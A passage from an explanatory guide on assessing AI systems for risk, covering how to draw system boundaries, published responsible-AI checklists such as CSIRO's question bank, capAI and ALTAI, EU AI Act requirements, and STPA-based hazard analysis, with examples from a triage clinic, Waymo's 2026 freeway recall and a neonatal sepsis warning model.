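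The narrow definition still has advantages for an assessor. Every item on a narrow list is something a person can identify, test and assign to an owner, and two assessors will produce similar lists. The broad definition has no natural place to stop. A clinic can't usefully answer a question about political and economic forces, and people who face many such questions on a checklist learn to write vague answers to all of them.

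Two rules from safety engineering help to decide where to draw the boundary. The handbook draws it around the parts over which the designers have some control. Kroll and colleagues describe systems safety as examining as much of a system's development, operation and management as is needed to trace the paths to a loss. Together, these rules suggest including a part if it could contribute to a loss and someone answerable to the assessment can change it. The manager's bonus meets both conditions. National health funding could contribute to a loss, but nobody at the clinic can change it, so it is recorded as an assumption. The colour of the waiting-room walls is left out because it has no plausible path to a loss.

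A weakness of the control rule is that an organisation can shrink its responsibilities by giving up control. If the clinic hires an outside firm to run the retraining, it could declare the retraining to be outside the boundary. But choosing the firm and writing the contract are also forms of control, and the rule requires only *some* control. The assessor must also still consider what lies outside the boundary. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, engineers can't control the wind and perhaps can't control where the nearest city is, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so they must plan for the worst case, in which the wind blows towards the city.

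### Parts that the assessor cannot inspect

The clinic did not build its model and can't look inside it. This is common. Lu and colleagues found that vendors often assemble products from commercial or open-source components. Some of their interviewees wanted each component to have an ethical credential, like the certificates for aircraft hardware, which would save every buyer from repeating the same tests. But as with the Boeing subsystem, the credential might not hold outside the setting where the certifier tested the component.

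Kroll and colleagues warn that accepting a manufacturer's word that failure is unlikely gives a false sense of control. Manufacturers tend to assume proper maintenance when they calculate failure rates, and organisations often multiply these rates together as though the failures were unrelated. Suppose the nurse's screen fails on one day in 1,000, and so does the spare. Multiplying the rates suggests that both will fail on one day in a million. But if both run the same security software, and a bad update to it causes half of each screen's failures, they will fail together on about one day in 2,000, or 500 times as often.

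Kroll and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a badly formatted update to a popular security program stopped a large fraction of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets. The clinic's inventory includes security software because it can stop the database and the screen at once, even though it has nothing to do with triage and few people would think to list it.

Buying a part can also leave the buyer unable to make some decisions about it. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) describes a hypothetical organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect, trained on data that neither the organisation nor the dialect's speakers own. If the speakers can't remove their data, or the owner closes later versions of the dataset, nobody involved in the release can fix the problem. The clinic could face the same problem if a patient asks it to delete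 a record that the supplier has already used for training.

When assessors can't inspect a part, they can still record its version, what the supplier has promised and under what conditions, and how the supplier will announce changes. The clinic can test the part's inputs and outputs and plan for what to do if it stops working. If the supplier won't answer a question, the right entry is "unknown", not "no known problems".

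### A hard case: Waymo and the closed freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had trouble keeping its cars out of freeway roadworks in 2026. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the defect as giving the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, updated their software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

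On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A spokesperson said in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) that the department acted because the cars kept entering zones where construction workers were present, even after the earlier corrections.

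Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June, it reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate, at 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These figures come from the assembled system on real roads, so they are better evidence of safety than any test of the cars' vision. But they are averages, so they don't rule out a serious hazard in one unusual setting. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds in Sataua's article that the software keeps changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded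 miles.

The OECD's definition of an AI system leaves out the road crews, the police and Waymo's own remote staff, who step in when a car has a problem. The remote staff are still easy to place inside the boundary, because Waymo directs them and the cars depend on them.

Road crews fail the control test because Waymo can't tell them what to do, so they belong outside the boundary. The worst-case assumption is that on some nights a sign will have fallen over, the cones will be in an odd pattern, and someone will be on foot in the closed lane. But the crews' signs, cones and closure schedules carry information across the boundary, and Waymo decides how its cars receive it. An assessor who listed only the car would ask whether it can recognise a closure sign. Listing the schedules too would lead them to ask who tells the fleet about tonight's roadworks, which is useful when closures are planned,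 as they were in Phoenix.

There is a stronger case for putting the police inside the boundary, because they give the cars orders. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that local emergency officials may close an area to driverless cars electronically. The company must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, and companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. (The announcement mentions no such channel for road crews, and some of the rules take effect in stages.) These officials direct the cars much as air traffic control directs a flight crew, so a diagram of who controls what should include them. But an officer who holds back traffic with a patrol car gives the order by where they drive. The diagram therefore needs one arrow from the police for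 electronic messages and another for what the car detects on the road, because the first alone would leave out the November incident.

Human drivers manage without a feed of closure schedules, and better software arguably would too. The recall report partly supports this, since much of the remedy was software that recognises construction zones more reliably and slows down in them. But Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help. Cars still entered a closure in November, so looking beyond the car was not sufficient either. The software update also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and police can hold back traffic anywhere.

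### How many interactions there are

Every part an assessor brings inside the boundary adds possible interactions. Each of n components can pair with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The clinic's 12 components make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. If each pair needed a question at each of the seven lifecycle stages, the checklist would have 462 questions, more than the CSIRO group's entire Responsible AI Question Bank. A thirteenth component would add 12 pairs and 84 questions. Doubling the inventory to 24 components would make 276 pairs, roughly quadrupling the work.

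Counting every possible pair greatly overstates the work, because most parts of a system aren't directly connected to each other and one question can cover a whole class of connections. The clinic's blood-pressure monitor, for example, isn't directly connected to the complaints procedure, so an assessor can drop that pair. Dropping every pair not joined by an arrow leaves 15 pairs.

| Class | Connections | A question for the class |
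|---|---|---|
| Data on its way to the model | receptionist → database; monitor → database; nurse → database; database → model | Who would notice a wrong or missing entry? |
| Scores leaving the model | model → screen; model → escalation rule | What happens if a score is late or missing? |
| Messages to staff | screen → nurse; escalation rule → nurse; nurse → doctor; complaints procedure → doctor | Can the person who gets the message act on it in time? |
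| Changes to the model | database → retraining; supplier → retraining; retraining → model | Who hears about a new version before it goes live? |
| Shared software | security software → database; security software → screen | What still works if this stops? |

Asking about 15 connections at each of seven stages takes 105 questions, while asking about five classes takes 35. Some of those will not apply, since nobody can receive a message from a system that has not been built. A list of about 30 questions is reasonable for a small clinic.

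The danger lies in the 51 pairs that the assessor dropped. The receptionist and the nurse are one of them, because neither sends the other any data or commands. But the receptionist sits in the waiting room and sees whom the nurse calls first. Suppose the receptionist notices that patients with "chest pain" in their record go in quickly, and starts typing it for anyone who looks frightened. The real chain is then a loop:

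> receptionist → database → model → screen → nurse → receptionist

The last arrow represents a habit, which no software diagram would show. As exaggerated entries accumulate, patients with real heart trouble wait behind people who are only anxious. The question about wrong entries might reveal this problem, but an assessor thinking of typing errors would probably accept an answer about spell-checking.

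Pruning the pairs is safer when the people who work in the system take part. In an afternoon, the assessor can read all fifty-one pairs aloud with the nurse and the receptionist. For each pair, the assessor can ask whether the two parts share a place, a person, a supplier or a piece of equipment, and whether either could learn from watching the other. The assessor should record the dropped pairs, with reasons, next to the list of what stays outside the system boundary.

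Even a perfect list of pairs would miss harm that arises only when three parts interact. For example, a new version of the model might give slightly lower scores and so trigger the escalation rule less often. This matters little while the nurse reads every file, but it can be dangerous once the nurse relies on the rule. Software testers can efficiently cover all pairs of settings, but writing questions for all 220 groups of three is impractical. Following the arrows from a possible loss back to its causes is a more promising way to find the few groups that matter.

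### Signs that the boundary is wrong

Incidents are the best test of a system boundary. After each one, the assessor can check whether the checklist had a question that would have revealed the problem if answered honestly and well. If it did, the answer was at fault. If it didn't, but the inventory included the parts and connections involved, the checklist needs another question. If the cause involved something the inventory left out, no question about the listed parts could have revealed the problem, and the assessor has to expand the boundary to include what was missing.

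If a repair requires changes to something that isn't on the list of parts, the list was probably too short. Waymo's recall report names a single component, the automated driving system, and classes the remedy as software, but the company also changed its operations.

Repeated findings of human error should also raise suspicion that the inventory is incomplete. Kroll and colleagues discuss the crash of Air France flight 447, for which the pilots took most of the blame. The autopilot had no malfunction that its certification recognised, and no certification covered the interaction between automation and crew, so the pilots were the only part left that could be at fault. An assessor who keeps reading that the nurse should have noticed a problem should check whether the inventory includes what the nurse could see.

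A boundary that is too wide produces no such incidents, so its faults are easier to overlook. The signs are components in the inventory with no named controller, and rows in the completed checklist marked "not applicable" or filled with answers that would suit any organisation. An assessor who finds many of these should move those items to the list of assumptions, where someone can still review them, and spend the time on the remaining connections.

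## What the existing checklists cover

The clinic now has an inventory of 12 components and 15 connections, and it needs questions to ask about them. Other organisations have already written hundreds that it could use. Checklists used to be scarce. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) sampled 121 laws, standards, tools and other ways of putting AI principles into practice, and only six were checklists. Published lists now range from a page of yes-or-no questions to banks of several hundred. None of the main lists covers retirement, non-AI components and interactions equally well, so most users will have to combine two or three.

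### The Responsible AI Question Bank

Some of the researchers behind the CSIRO interviews later helped build the fullest list so far. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023) presents the first version, and *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) presents a revised one.

One checklist condenses 382 questions from five frameworks into 293, sorted under Australia's eight ethics principles. The frameworks are the European list known as ALTAI, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the AI Assurance Framework of the Australian state of New South Wales, Microsoft's impact assessment guide, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each question is labeled with its source framework, so a user can look up the original wording.

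The revised bank has 245 questions in 26 categories. The team added ten questions to reflect the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and 22 from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Both deal at length with responsibilities and record-keeping, which may be why accountability questions rose from 36 to 57 while the bank as a whole shrank.

Each question has a level, so that nobody has to answer all of them. Level 1 questions are broad and meant for executives, level 2 questions are for managers, and level 3 questions are for the people who build the system. On explainability, an executive might have to say whether all users can understand the outcome, a manager whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer whether the team tried the simplest model that would do the job. The assessor asks the top question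 in each category and then decides whether to go deeper or move on.

This saves time only if the first answer is right. At the clinic, the medical director might say that everyone understands the urgency scores. The assessor would then move on without asking the nurse, who knows that the screen shows a number without any reasons. It would be safer to ask someone who works with the system daily at least one detailed question in every category.

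The question bank has 57 questions on accountability and only four on contestability. It also had four on contestability in 2023, when only two of the five frameworks merged to make it contributed any, so it inherited this gap from its sources. The gap is a little smaller than these counts suggest, because the 2023 version puts questions about redress under accountability, including whether people harmed by the system can get the harm put right. An assessor interested mainly in appeals should search under both headings.

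Each question in the revised bank also has a tag for one or more of seven lifecycle stages, none of which is retirement. CSIRO's web page for the bank, *Question Bank for Safe and Responsible AI Risk Assessment*, says the bank "ensures that no aspect of risk management is overlooked" and mentions an interactive version that users can filter by stage. A question about shutting a system down could still have another stage's tag, but a clinic retiring its triage tool can't filter for retirement questions.

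It is harder to judge whether the question bank covers connections between components. Lee and colleagues linked related questions, which Xia and colleagues had found many frameworks failed to do, but those links don't show whether any question is about how components affect each other. The 2023 paper prints 21 sample questions on accountability, transparency and reliability. Four concern whether people can understand the system's decisions or learn the reasons for them. Another, taken from Microsoft, concerns whether conditions in the place of deployment would affect performance. None covers what a fault in one component would do to another, or how staff might change their behaviour after months of seeing the scores. The rest of the bank may contain such questions, so anyone who wants them should search the full bank before adopting it.

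### What two trials found

In January and February 2023, the team tried an early version on eight AI projects at a national research organisation, including one developing a design tool for AI and another using AI to discover drugs. In each session, an assessor interviewed one to four project members for about an hour and a half, with one or two observers present, and recorded each risk and its causes in a register.

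The assessor asked three to five questions on each of the eight principles, or 24 to 40 in all, at most 14% of the 293 questions in the 2023 version. The assessor had roughly two to four minutes per question, and at that pace today's 245 questions would take nine to fifteen hours. The trial therefore tested a short interview drawn from the question bank, and the choice of questions mattered as much as how much the bank covered.

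Some projects, including two that Lee and colleagues single out, had high risks in privacy, reliability and transparency. Most had low risks in contestability, but this result is hard to interpret. The projects were at an early stage and mainly research, so there may have been few decisions for anyone to contest. A handful of questions may also have been too few to find contestability risks.

Participants found the questions useful for identifying risks but complained that some were irrelevant to their project's current stage. The revised bank tags questions by stage to address this. The developers of a prototype chatbot that answers questions about AI risk wanted to use the bank in their product, but they said it lacked concrete measures of risk.

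Alphinity and CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024) describes the other trial, a framework for investors. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, three headings many investors use to assess a company's conduct.) Alphinity, an Australian investment manager, wanted to know whether the companies it might invest in were using AI responsibly. The framework has three steps, and each takes more work than the last. An investor first checks whether the company uses AI in any of 27 important ways, then scores it on ten signs of good governance, such as having a director with technology experience. Only companies with high risks go on to the third step, 42 questions drawn from the bank, each scored from 0 to 5.

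While designing the framework, the researchers interviewed 28 listed companies and asked each one only five to ten questions. They published lessons from the interviews and a worked example of a consumer company, but not the 28 companies' scores on the 42 questions. The interviews therefore show what investors might need to ask, but not how well the 42 questions work.

About 40% of the companies had an internal policy on responsible AI, but only 10% had published one. Many had not thought about managing AI risks through what they buy, which matters for organisations like the clinic that get their model from a supplier. No company raised human rights as a concern, and similarly, few of CSIRO's own scientists had raised human-centred values in 2021. These results may understate the problem, because 34% of the companies invited declined to take part, some because their use of AI was not mature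 enough.

Neither trial could show that assessors find more problems with the bank than they would through a sensible conversation. Neither had a comparison group, such as a second assessor who examined the same projects without the bank. No one checked later whether a project had caused harm and whether the assessor had foreseen it. The bank's creators ran the first trial and helped to run the second. A stronger trial would have two teams assess the same systems, one with the bank and one without, and compare their findings with the incidents of the following year or two. It would have to use systems already in operation, since early research projects have few incidents to count.

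### Why a yes needs evidence

Lee and colleagues want every yes answer backed by evidence and, where possible, a measurement. They had already said in 2023 that they planned to add metrics and scoring methods to avoid subjective decisions. The investor interviews give another reason to ask for evidence, because Alphinity and CSIRO repeatedly found companies that had a responsible AI framework but showed little evidence of having put it into practice. Such a company could truthfully answer yes when asked whether it has a framework.

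Suppose a checklist asks whether a doctor responds when the triage tool's escalation rule is triggered, and the medical director says yes. The written procedure is weak evidence for this answer because it describes what should happen, so the phone log is a better source. If the log shows that the nurse called a doctor under this rule 40 times last month and a doctor answered within five minutes 30 times, the accurate answer is "within five minutes, three times out of four". The clinic can then decide whether that rate is good enough and compare it with next month's.

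The investor report gives example metrics for 18 of its 42 questions, and some fit their questions well. One question is whether a company tells users when they are dealing with AI, and the suggested metric is the percentage of interactions in which users are notified. Other metrics are less helpful because they don't measure what the question is about. For example, one question is whether the company monitors AI more closely in critical operations, but the suggested metric is the number of critical systems that contain AI, which would be the same whether or not anyone monitored them.

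The report suggests the number of complaints as a metric for contestability, but this number could mislead an assessor. If the clinic receives no complaints about its queue, patients may be content, or they may not know that a model helped to order it. The clinic would learn more by also asking a few patients whether they know how to complain. The report offers no metric for two of the 18 questions, one on protecting the people affected by a system and one on accessibility, so an assessor would have to rely on documents and interviews for these.

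Some checklists require more than a tick but less than a measurement. The Australian Government's *Transparency and explainability*, part of its framework for assessing uses of AI, requires an explanation for every answer of yes, no or "not applicable". Explaining "not applicable" is especially valuable because that answer is the easiest way to avoid an awkward question.

A list also needs a rule for questions that nobody can answer. The *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft*, which uses the Australian Capital Territory's scale of risk, tells teams to treat these questions as medium risks, start with a pilot and watch closely for harm. The clinic could do this if its supplier refuses to say how it trained the model. The rule gives teams a reason to look for an answer they expect to be reassuring, but a team that suspects a high risk can keep the medium rating by not looking. "Medium"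 should therefore be the minimum rating for an unanswered question about serious injury.

### Six other lists compared

The main alternatives to the bank have different purposes. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, finalised in July 2020 after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, is a voluntary self-assessment with seven headings, from human oversight to accountability. The law blog Inside Privacy noted at the time that organisations may add or ignore elements as they see fit. Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, also from 2020, covers only fairness, and researchers designed it with practitioners.

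The University of Oxford's *capAI* (March 2022) is a 40-item procedure to help companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft. Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, developed its Aletheia Framework for its own use of AI and then published it. Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, is voluntary and describes results an organisation should achieve instead of questions to answer.

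| List | Lifecycle stages | Non-AI components | Interactions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Question Bank | Seven, without retirement | Mainly people and procedures | Few in the published samples | Expected for each yes |
| ALTAI | Planning to operation | Users, oversight, redress | Users' over-reliance on the system | Self-assessment, no fixed form |
| Microsoft's fairness checklist | Six, from first idea to later changes | The team and affected groups | Few, and only about fairness | No fixed form; teams adapt the list |
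| *capAI* | Five, with retirement | Named staff, complaints process | Explicit only at retirement | Supporting information for each item |
| Aletheia Framework | Identifying a need to reviewing the product | Accountable person, expert approver | Five checks around live decisions | An expert's approval |
| Canada's assessment | Design, then again before launch | Staff, procedures, appeals | Links to other IT systems | Scored answers, published |
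| NIST's framework | All, with retirement | All, including bought software | Recognised as a risk, no set questions | Documents in a form the user chooses |

#### Stages

Most lists concentrate on the early stages, even when they cover the later ones. Of *capAI*'s 40 items, nine are about design, 11 about development, 11 about evaluation, seven about operation and two about retirement. The imbalance is greater in CDDO's *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3*, a UK government list that sets out the Home Office's approach. It has 87 questions on planning and design, 20 on development, 17 on testing, 11 on deployment and 11 on monitoring, but no retirement stage.

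The focus on planning is reasonable, because *capAI* explains that the most critical decisions come early, and changing a design is usually cheaper than changing a working system. But *capAI* also warns that even an AI system that performs well at launch will gradually decay, and that most practitioners underrate the importance of operation. The nurse who stops opening low-scoring patients' files after some months would have given good answers to all 87 of the Home Office's planning questions.

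The Home Office list includes a grid showing how many questions address each ethical concern at each stage, a feature every checklist should copy. With 15 concerns and five stages, the grid has 75 cells, and 36 of them are empty. All four questions on social and democratic impact, for instance, belong to a single stage. Some cells should be empty, but the grid lets a reader ask about each one. It also shows the list's emphasis, with 25 questions on complying with the law and four on human control.

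The Australian Government's *Basic information*, another part of its assessment framework, lists retirement as a stage, which may include evaluation, decommissioning and moving data elsewhere. Moving from one stage to another also triggers a review of the assessment. This is a simple way to avoid the "done-once-and-forget" pattern that Lu and colleagues criticised, although a system can change a great deal while it remains in operation.

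#### Components

Lists also differ in how far they look beyond data and models. In *capAI*, 21 of the 40 items concern the data or the model's performance, including every item in the development stage. Others cover the organisation's values, the complaints process and the handling of problems. *capAI* assigns each item to a senior manager, the project manager, the product owner or a data scientist to answer. It assigns none to people who use the system or are affected by its decisions, so at the clinic neither the nurse nor a patient would answer any of the items.

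The Queensland Government's *FAIRA framework* instead starts with an analysis of the system's components, which covers technical parts, system design and human interaction, and then assesses the system against a set of values. An assessor with an inventory like the clinic's has already done much of the first step. NIST's framework also calls on organisations to map the risks of all components, including software and data from other companies, but leaves them to work out how.

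#### Interactions

The existing lists cover interactions, but less well than they cover anything else. ALTAI asks whether people might rely on the system too much and what the organisation does to prevent this. A careful answer from the clinic could reveal that the nurse has stopped opening files. Rolls-Royce's flow chart for Aletheia puts five checks around the system's decisions once it is in production, and treats the algorithm itself as a black box. Such checks can catch a bad output whatever its cause, such as a weak model or a faulty sensor.

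*Auditing AI systems in practice* reproduces PLOT4ai, a set of 86 cards with more specific questions about possible threats from AI systems. One card covers whether the channels that supply live data could fail, and includes advice to estimate what would happen to the model if a sensor stopped or sent corrupted data. Another covers whether the team can receive and process updates from an outside source on time. A third covers the security of the interfaces through which programs exchange data. In the clinic, the first card applies to the path data takes from the blood-pressure monitor to the database and then to the model.

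Ordinary questions about data can reveal an interaction by accident. *capAI* requires a plan for monitoring data drift, which means changes in the incoming data. The receptionist's exaggerated "chest pain" entries would make that complaint more common in the clinic's records, and the monitoring might raise an alarm without identifying the cause. A data scientist could conclude that more patients had heart trouble and retrain the model on the exaggerated records, which would make matters worse.

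#### Evidence

Of the lists in the table, *capAI* is the most explicit about evidence, since it states what should accompany each of its 40 items. Some requirements are demanding, such as an analysis of how the model fails or a record of its performance in actual use. However, 16 items require only a description, usually a short one, and three more require only an outline. The person responsible for the work can write these in a few minutes, and a fluent description of a complaints process does not prove that anyone has used it. An assessor can strengthen such items by asking for the most recent example, such as the last complaint and its outcome.

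Publishing the results is another way to make people answer carefully. Canada's departments must publish the results of their assessments. *capAI* produces a confidential internal review, a summary for a public EU database, and an optional scorecard for customers. Confidential reviews may be franker, because staff can admit to problems without alarming customers. But outsiders can correct only what they can see, so a public summary should at least list the questions the organisation could not answer.

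### What law and standards require

Anyone who supplies or uses AI in the EU has to start from the AI Act, whichever checklist they prefer. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that triage patients in emergency care. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks throughout its lifecycle, keep technical documentation and, before selling it, show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements.

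Several requirements apply to the whole system, not just the model. The documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. The people who oversee it must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. If the system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the supplier must reduce the risk of a feedback loop in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Retraining the clinic's model on the nurse's decisions would create such a loop.

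After the sale, the supplier must collect and analyse data about the system's performance for as long as the system is in use and, where relevant, study how it interacts with other AI systems. That clause doesn't mention interactions with ordinary software or with staff, so a supplier could satisfy it without learning about the clinic's security software. The organisation using the system must monitor how it works, tell the supplier about risks it discovers, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The supplier therefore relies heavily on the clinic to notice and report problems.

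The Act has few provisions on retirement, although it requires the supplier to keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. A clinic that wants to know what will happen to its patients' data when the tool is switched off needs to cover this in its contract. The two retirement items in *capAI* are a good basis for this because they cover stored records, continued access to the model and connections to other systems.

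The Act came into force in August 2024, and its original text applied most of the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. Because deadlines and article numbers can change, a checklist should record which version of the Act it follows. *capAI*, for example, follows the Commission's original proposal of April 2021, in which Article 51 covers the registration of high-risk systems, but this became Article 49 in the adopted Act.

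Two international standards also apply to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside body can certify that a company meets them. A certificate shows that the supplier has a process for assessing its systems, but not that the triage tool is safe in this clinic. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, explains how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society, when in the lifecycle to do so, and how to document the results. It contains only guidance, with no requirements that an organisation could fail to meet. Some collections of checklists, including *Auditing AI systems in practice*, still describe it as a draft.

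### Choosing a list for the clinic

The clinic can begin with a screening list to find out how much work the system needs. The Australian Government's *AI screening questions* (2026) fits on a few pages, and a yes to any question means the system may need closer oversight. One warning sign is a decision process that nobody can explain. On most of the other lists a yes is a good sign, so nobody should combine answers from different lists into a single score.

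The clinic and its supplier should then divide the remaining questions according to who can answer them. The supplier should answer most of *capAI*, since the clinic does not know which settings the supplier chose when it trained the model. The clinic can answer the question bank's level 1 and level 2 questions about complaints, staff and responsibility. Where the clinic has a particular concern, it should add questions from a specialist list. For example, if it serves many people with disabilities, it could use Zowghi and Bano's (2026) question bank on diversity and inclusion, which has 23 questions about AI systems as a whole and 28 about governance.

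For the connections, the clinic can look for a published question that matches each of the five classes in its inventory.

| Class of connection | Nearest published question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data on its way to the model | Could the channels for live data fail? (PLOT4ai) | Whether staff have changed what they type in |
| Scores leaving the model | Has the team dealt with the risks in how it delivers the model's results? (*capAI*) | What the nurse does when a score is missing |
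| Messages to staff | Could people rely on the system too much? (ALTAI) | Whether the doctor can come in time |
| Changes to the model | Is there a strategy for updates? (*capAI*) | Who tells the nurse about a new version |
| Shared software | Has the organisation mapped the risks of bought software? (adapted from NIST) | Which components would stop at the same moment |

Every class has a question that is at least partly relevant, so the clinic has a starting point. But it could answer all five satisfactorily and still miss the receptionist's new habit or a nurse who hasn't heard about an update. The clinic will have to write the missing questions itself, because they depend on how it works, which the publisher of a general list can't know.

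## Finding harmful interactions and turning them into questions

The clinic still has to write questions about its own receptionist, screens and night shifts. A longer general checklist would not include them, because it would still describe the connections that systems usually have.

Hazard analysis is a more orderly way for the clinic to find out what might go wrong than asking everyone in a meeting. A meeting would produce some useful questions, but nobody could tell afterwards which connections it had overlooked. In a hazard analysis, an analyst starts with the outcomes people want to avoid and works back through each command and piece of feedback that could contribute to them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation and nuclear power, suits this task because it treats accidents as failures of control, and control can fail while every component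 works as designed.

### The four steps of STPA

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent, and then the hazards that would lead to them under worst-case conditions. At the clinic, an unread score for a patient with a heart attack is a hazard even on a day when a doctor happens to walk past and notice the patient.
2. **The control diagram.** The analyst draws the hierarchy of commands and feedback. A controller is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions and acts on something else, which is the controlled process. Its commands, called control actions, constrain what the controlled process does. Each controller has a way of deciding, called its control algorithm, and a picture of the thing it controls, called its process model. A person's process model is simply what they believe.
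3. **Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each control action and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities: the action is missing, it is given when it shouldn't be or given wrongly, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long.
4. **Loss scenarios.** For each unsafe control action, the analyst works out why it might happen. The controller may have a bad rule or a false belief, feedback may be missing or wrong, or a part may be broken.

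If a score passes the clinic's threshold and the nurse doesn't call a doctor, that is an unsafe control action. One loss scenario is that nobody answered the nurse's last three calls, so the nurse has stopped trying. The scenario is more useful for a checklist than the unsafe action because it points to something the clinic can look up and change.

### A warning system for premature babies

Premature babies can develop late-onset sepsis, a dangerous illness caused by infections they catch from their surroundings after the first week of life. It is hard to diagnose in time because its symptoms resemble those of other conditions and a blood culture helps little until the disease has advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, and these drugs have harmful side effects. A hospital in the Netherlands has been developing a linear regression model to warn physicians before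 anyone suspects sepsis.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed this sepsis model as one of three cases from which they developed PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), an adaptation of STPA. The paper lists four losses for the model: death or injury of an infant, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation, and loss of patient privacy. Its supplement adds a fifth, loss of quality of both the care and the technology.

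They drew three system boundaries, one around each kind of work that people do with the model, and made a separate analysis inside each.

#### Collecting the data

The controllers here are the data collection team, the hospital's database manager and the data processing team, although the same people collected and processed the data. One of the five hazards is that the training data may contain features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order an extra test when they are worried about a baby, the presence of that test will predict sepsis very well. A model that learned from it would do well on old records, but on the ward it would tend to give no warning until a doctor was already worried and no longer needed one. This could happen even if the doctors acted correctly and the model learned accurately from their records.

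#### Building the model

The development team controls the choice of model, the tuning of its settings and a simulation of how it would perform over time. A physician advises the team but doesn't control it. Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions, several of which came from making decisions before asking a clinician. For example, a team might tune the model for the best average accuracy when the ward most needs early detection.

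#### Using it on the ward

The last diagram contains the physician, the medical laboratory, the patient and the warning system. The three hazards are that the physician misunderstands the model's output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late.

This boundary needed two versions of the diagram. If physicians are free to ignore the alarm, the physician is at the top and the alarm is feedback, like a thermometer reading. If hospital policy requires physicians to use the alarm, the warning system becomes a controller. It moves above the physician and the alarm becomes a control action, even though the software is the same.

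With the alarm as a control action, there are three control actions on the ward and twelve unsafe versions of them, which fall into these groups:

| Control action | Missing | Unneeded or mistaken | Badly timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning system alerts the physician | No alarm when the risk is high | False alarm, or too many alarms | Alarm comes late |
| Physician orders a blood culture | No test when the infant needs one | Test without need | Too early or too late |
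| Physician diagnoses and prescribes | No treatment for an infant with sepsis | Treatment after misreading the output | Too early or too late |

If the alarm is optional, the table no longer has a row for it, and the fourth step covers its faults as missing or wrong feedback. Responsibility for those faults also changes, because a hospital that requires physicians to follow an alarm can't reasonably blame a physician for following a false one.

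An official policy may not settle which diagram is right. Suppose the policy makes the alarm optional, but physicians expect to be blamed if they ignore it and a baby falls ill. Fear of damage to their reputation, which is already on the list of losses, gives them a reason to obey the alarm, so it controls them in practice.

In the scenario where a physician misreads an alarm, the model estimates a raised risk of sepsis and the physician believes it has detected an infection. The physician prescribes antibiotics without considering other causes, but the baby has a different illness. The false belief (the loss scenario) leads to a mistaken prescription (the unsafe control action), then to a wrong diagnosis (the hazard) and an injured infant (the loss). An audit of the model's accuracy could find nothing wrong, because a model that estimates risk correctly will still raise some alarms for babies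 who don't have sepsis.

A physician who has come to trust the system may also wrongly assume that the baby is well when no alarm sounds. If too many alarms are false, staff may start to ignore them or switch them off, and so miss a correct one.

Nobody has observed these events on the ward. The model was running in shadow mode, making predictions that clinicians did not use for diagnosis. The analysis relied mainly on a published article about the model and conversations with two people who helped build it. The scenarios are therefore reasons to check for problems at the hospital, but they do not show that any exist.

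### Turning scenarios into questions

PHASE ends with a list of loss scenarios. Its guideline explains that the next step is to write safety requirements, but leaves that step out of its scope. Someone making a checklist can get from a scenario to a question in four moves:

1. Turn the scenario into a condition that must hold.
2. Decide what evidence would show whether it holds.
3. Name a person who can change the situation if it doesn't.
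4. List the events that would make the answer out of date.

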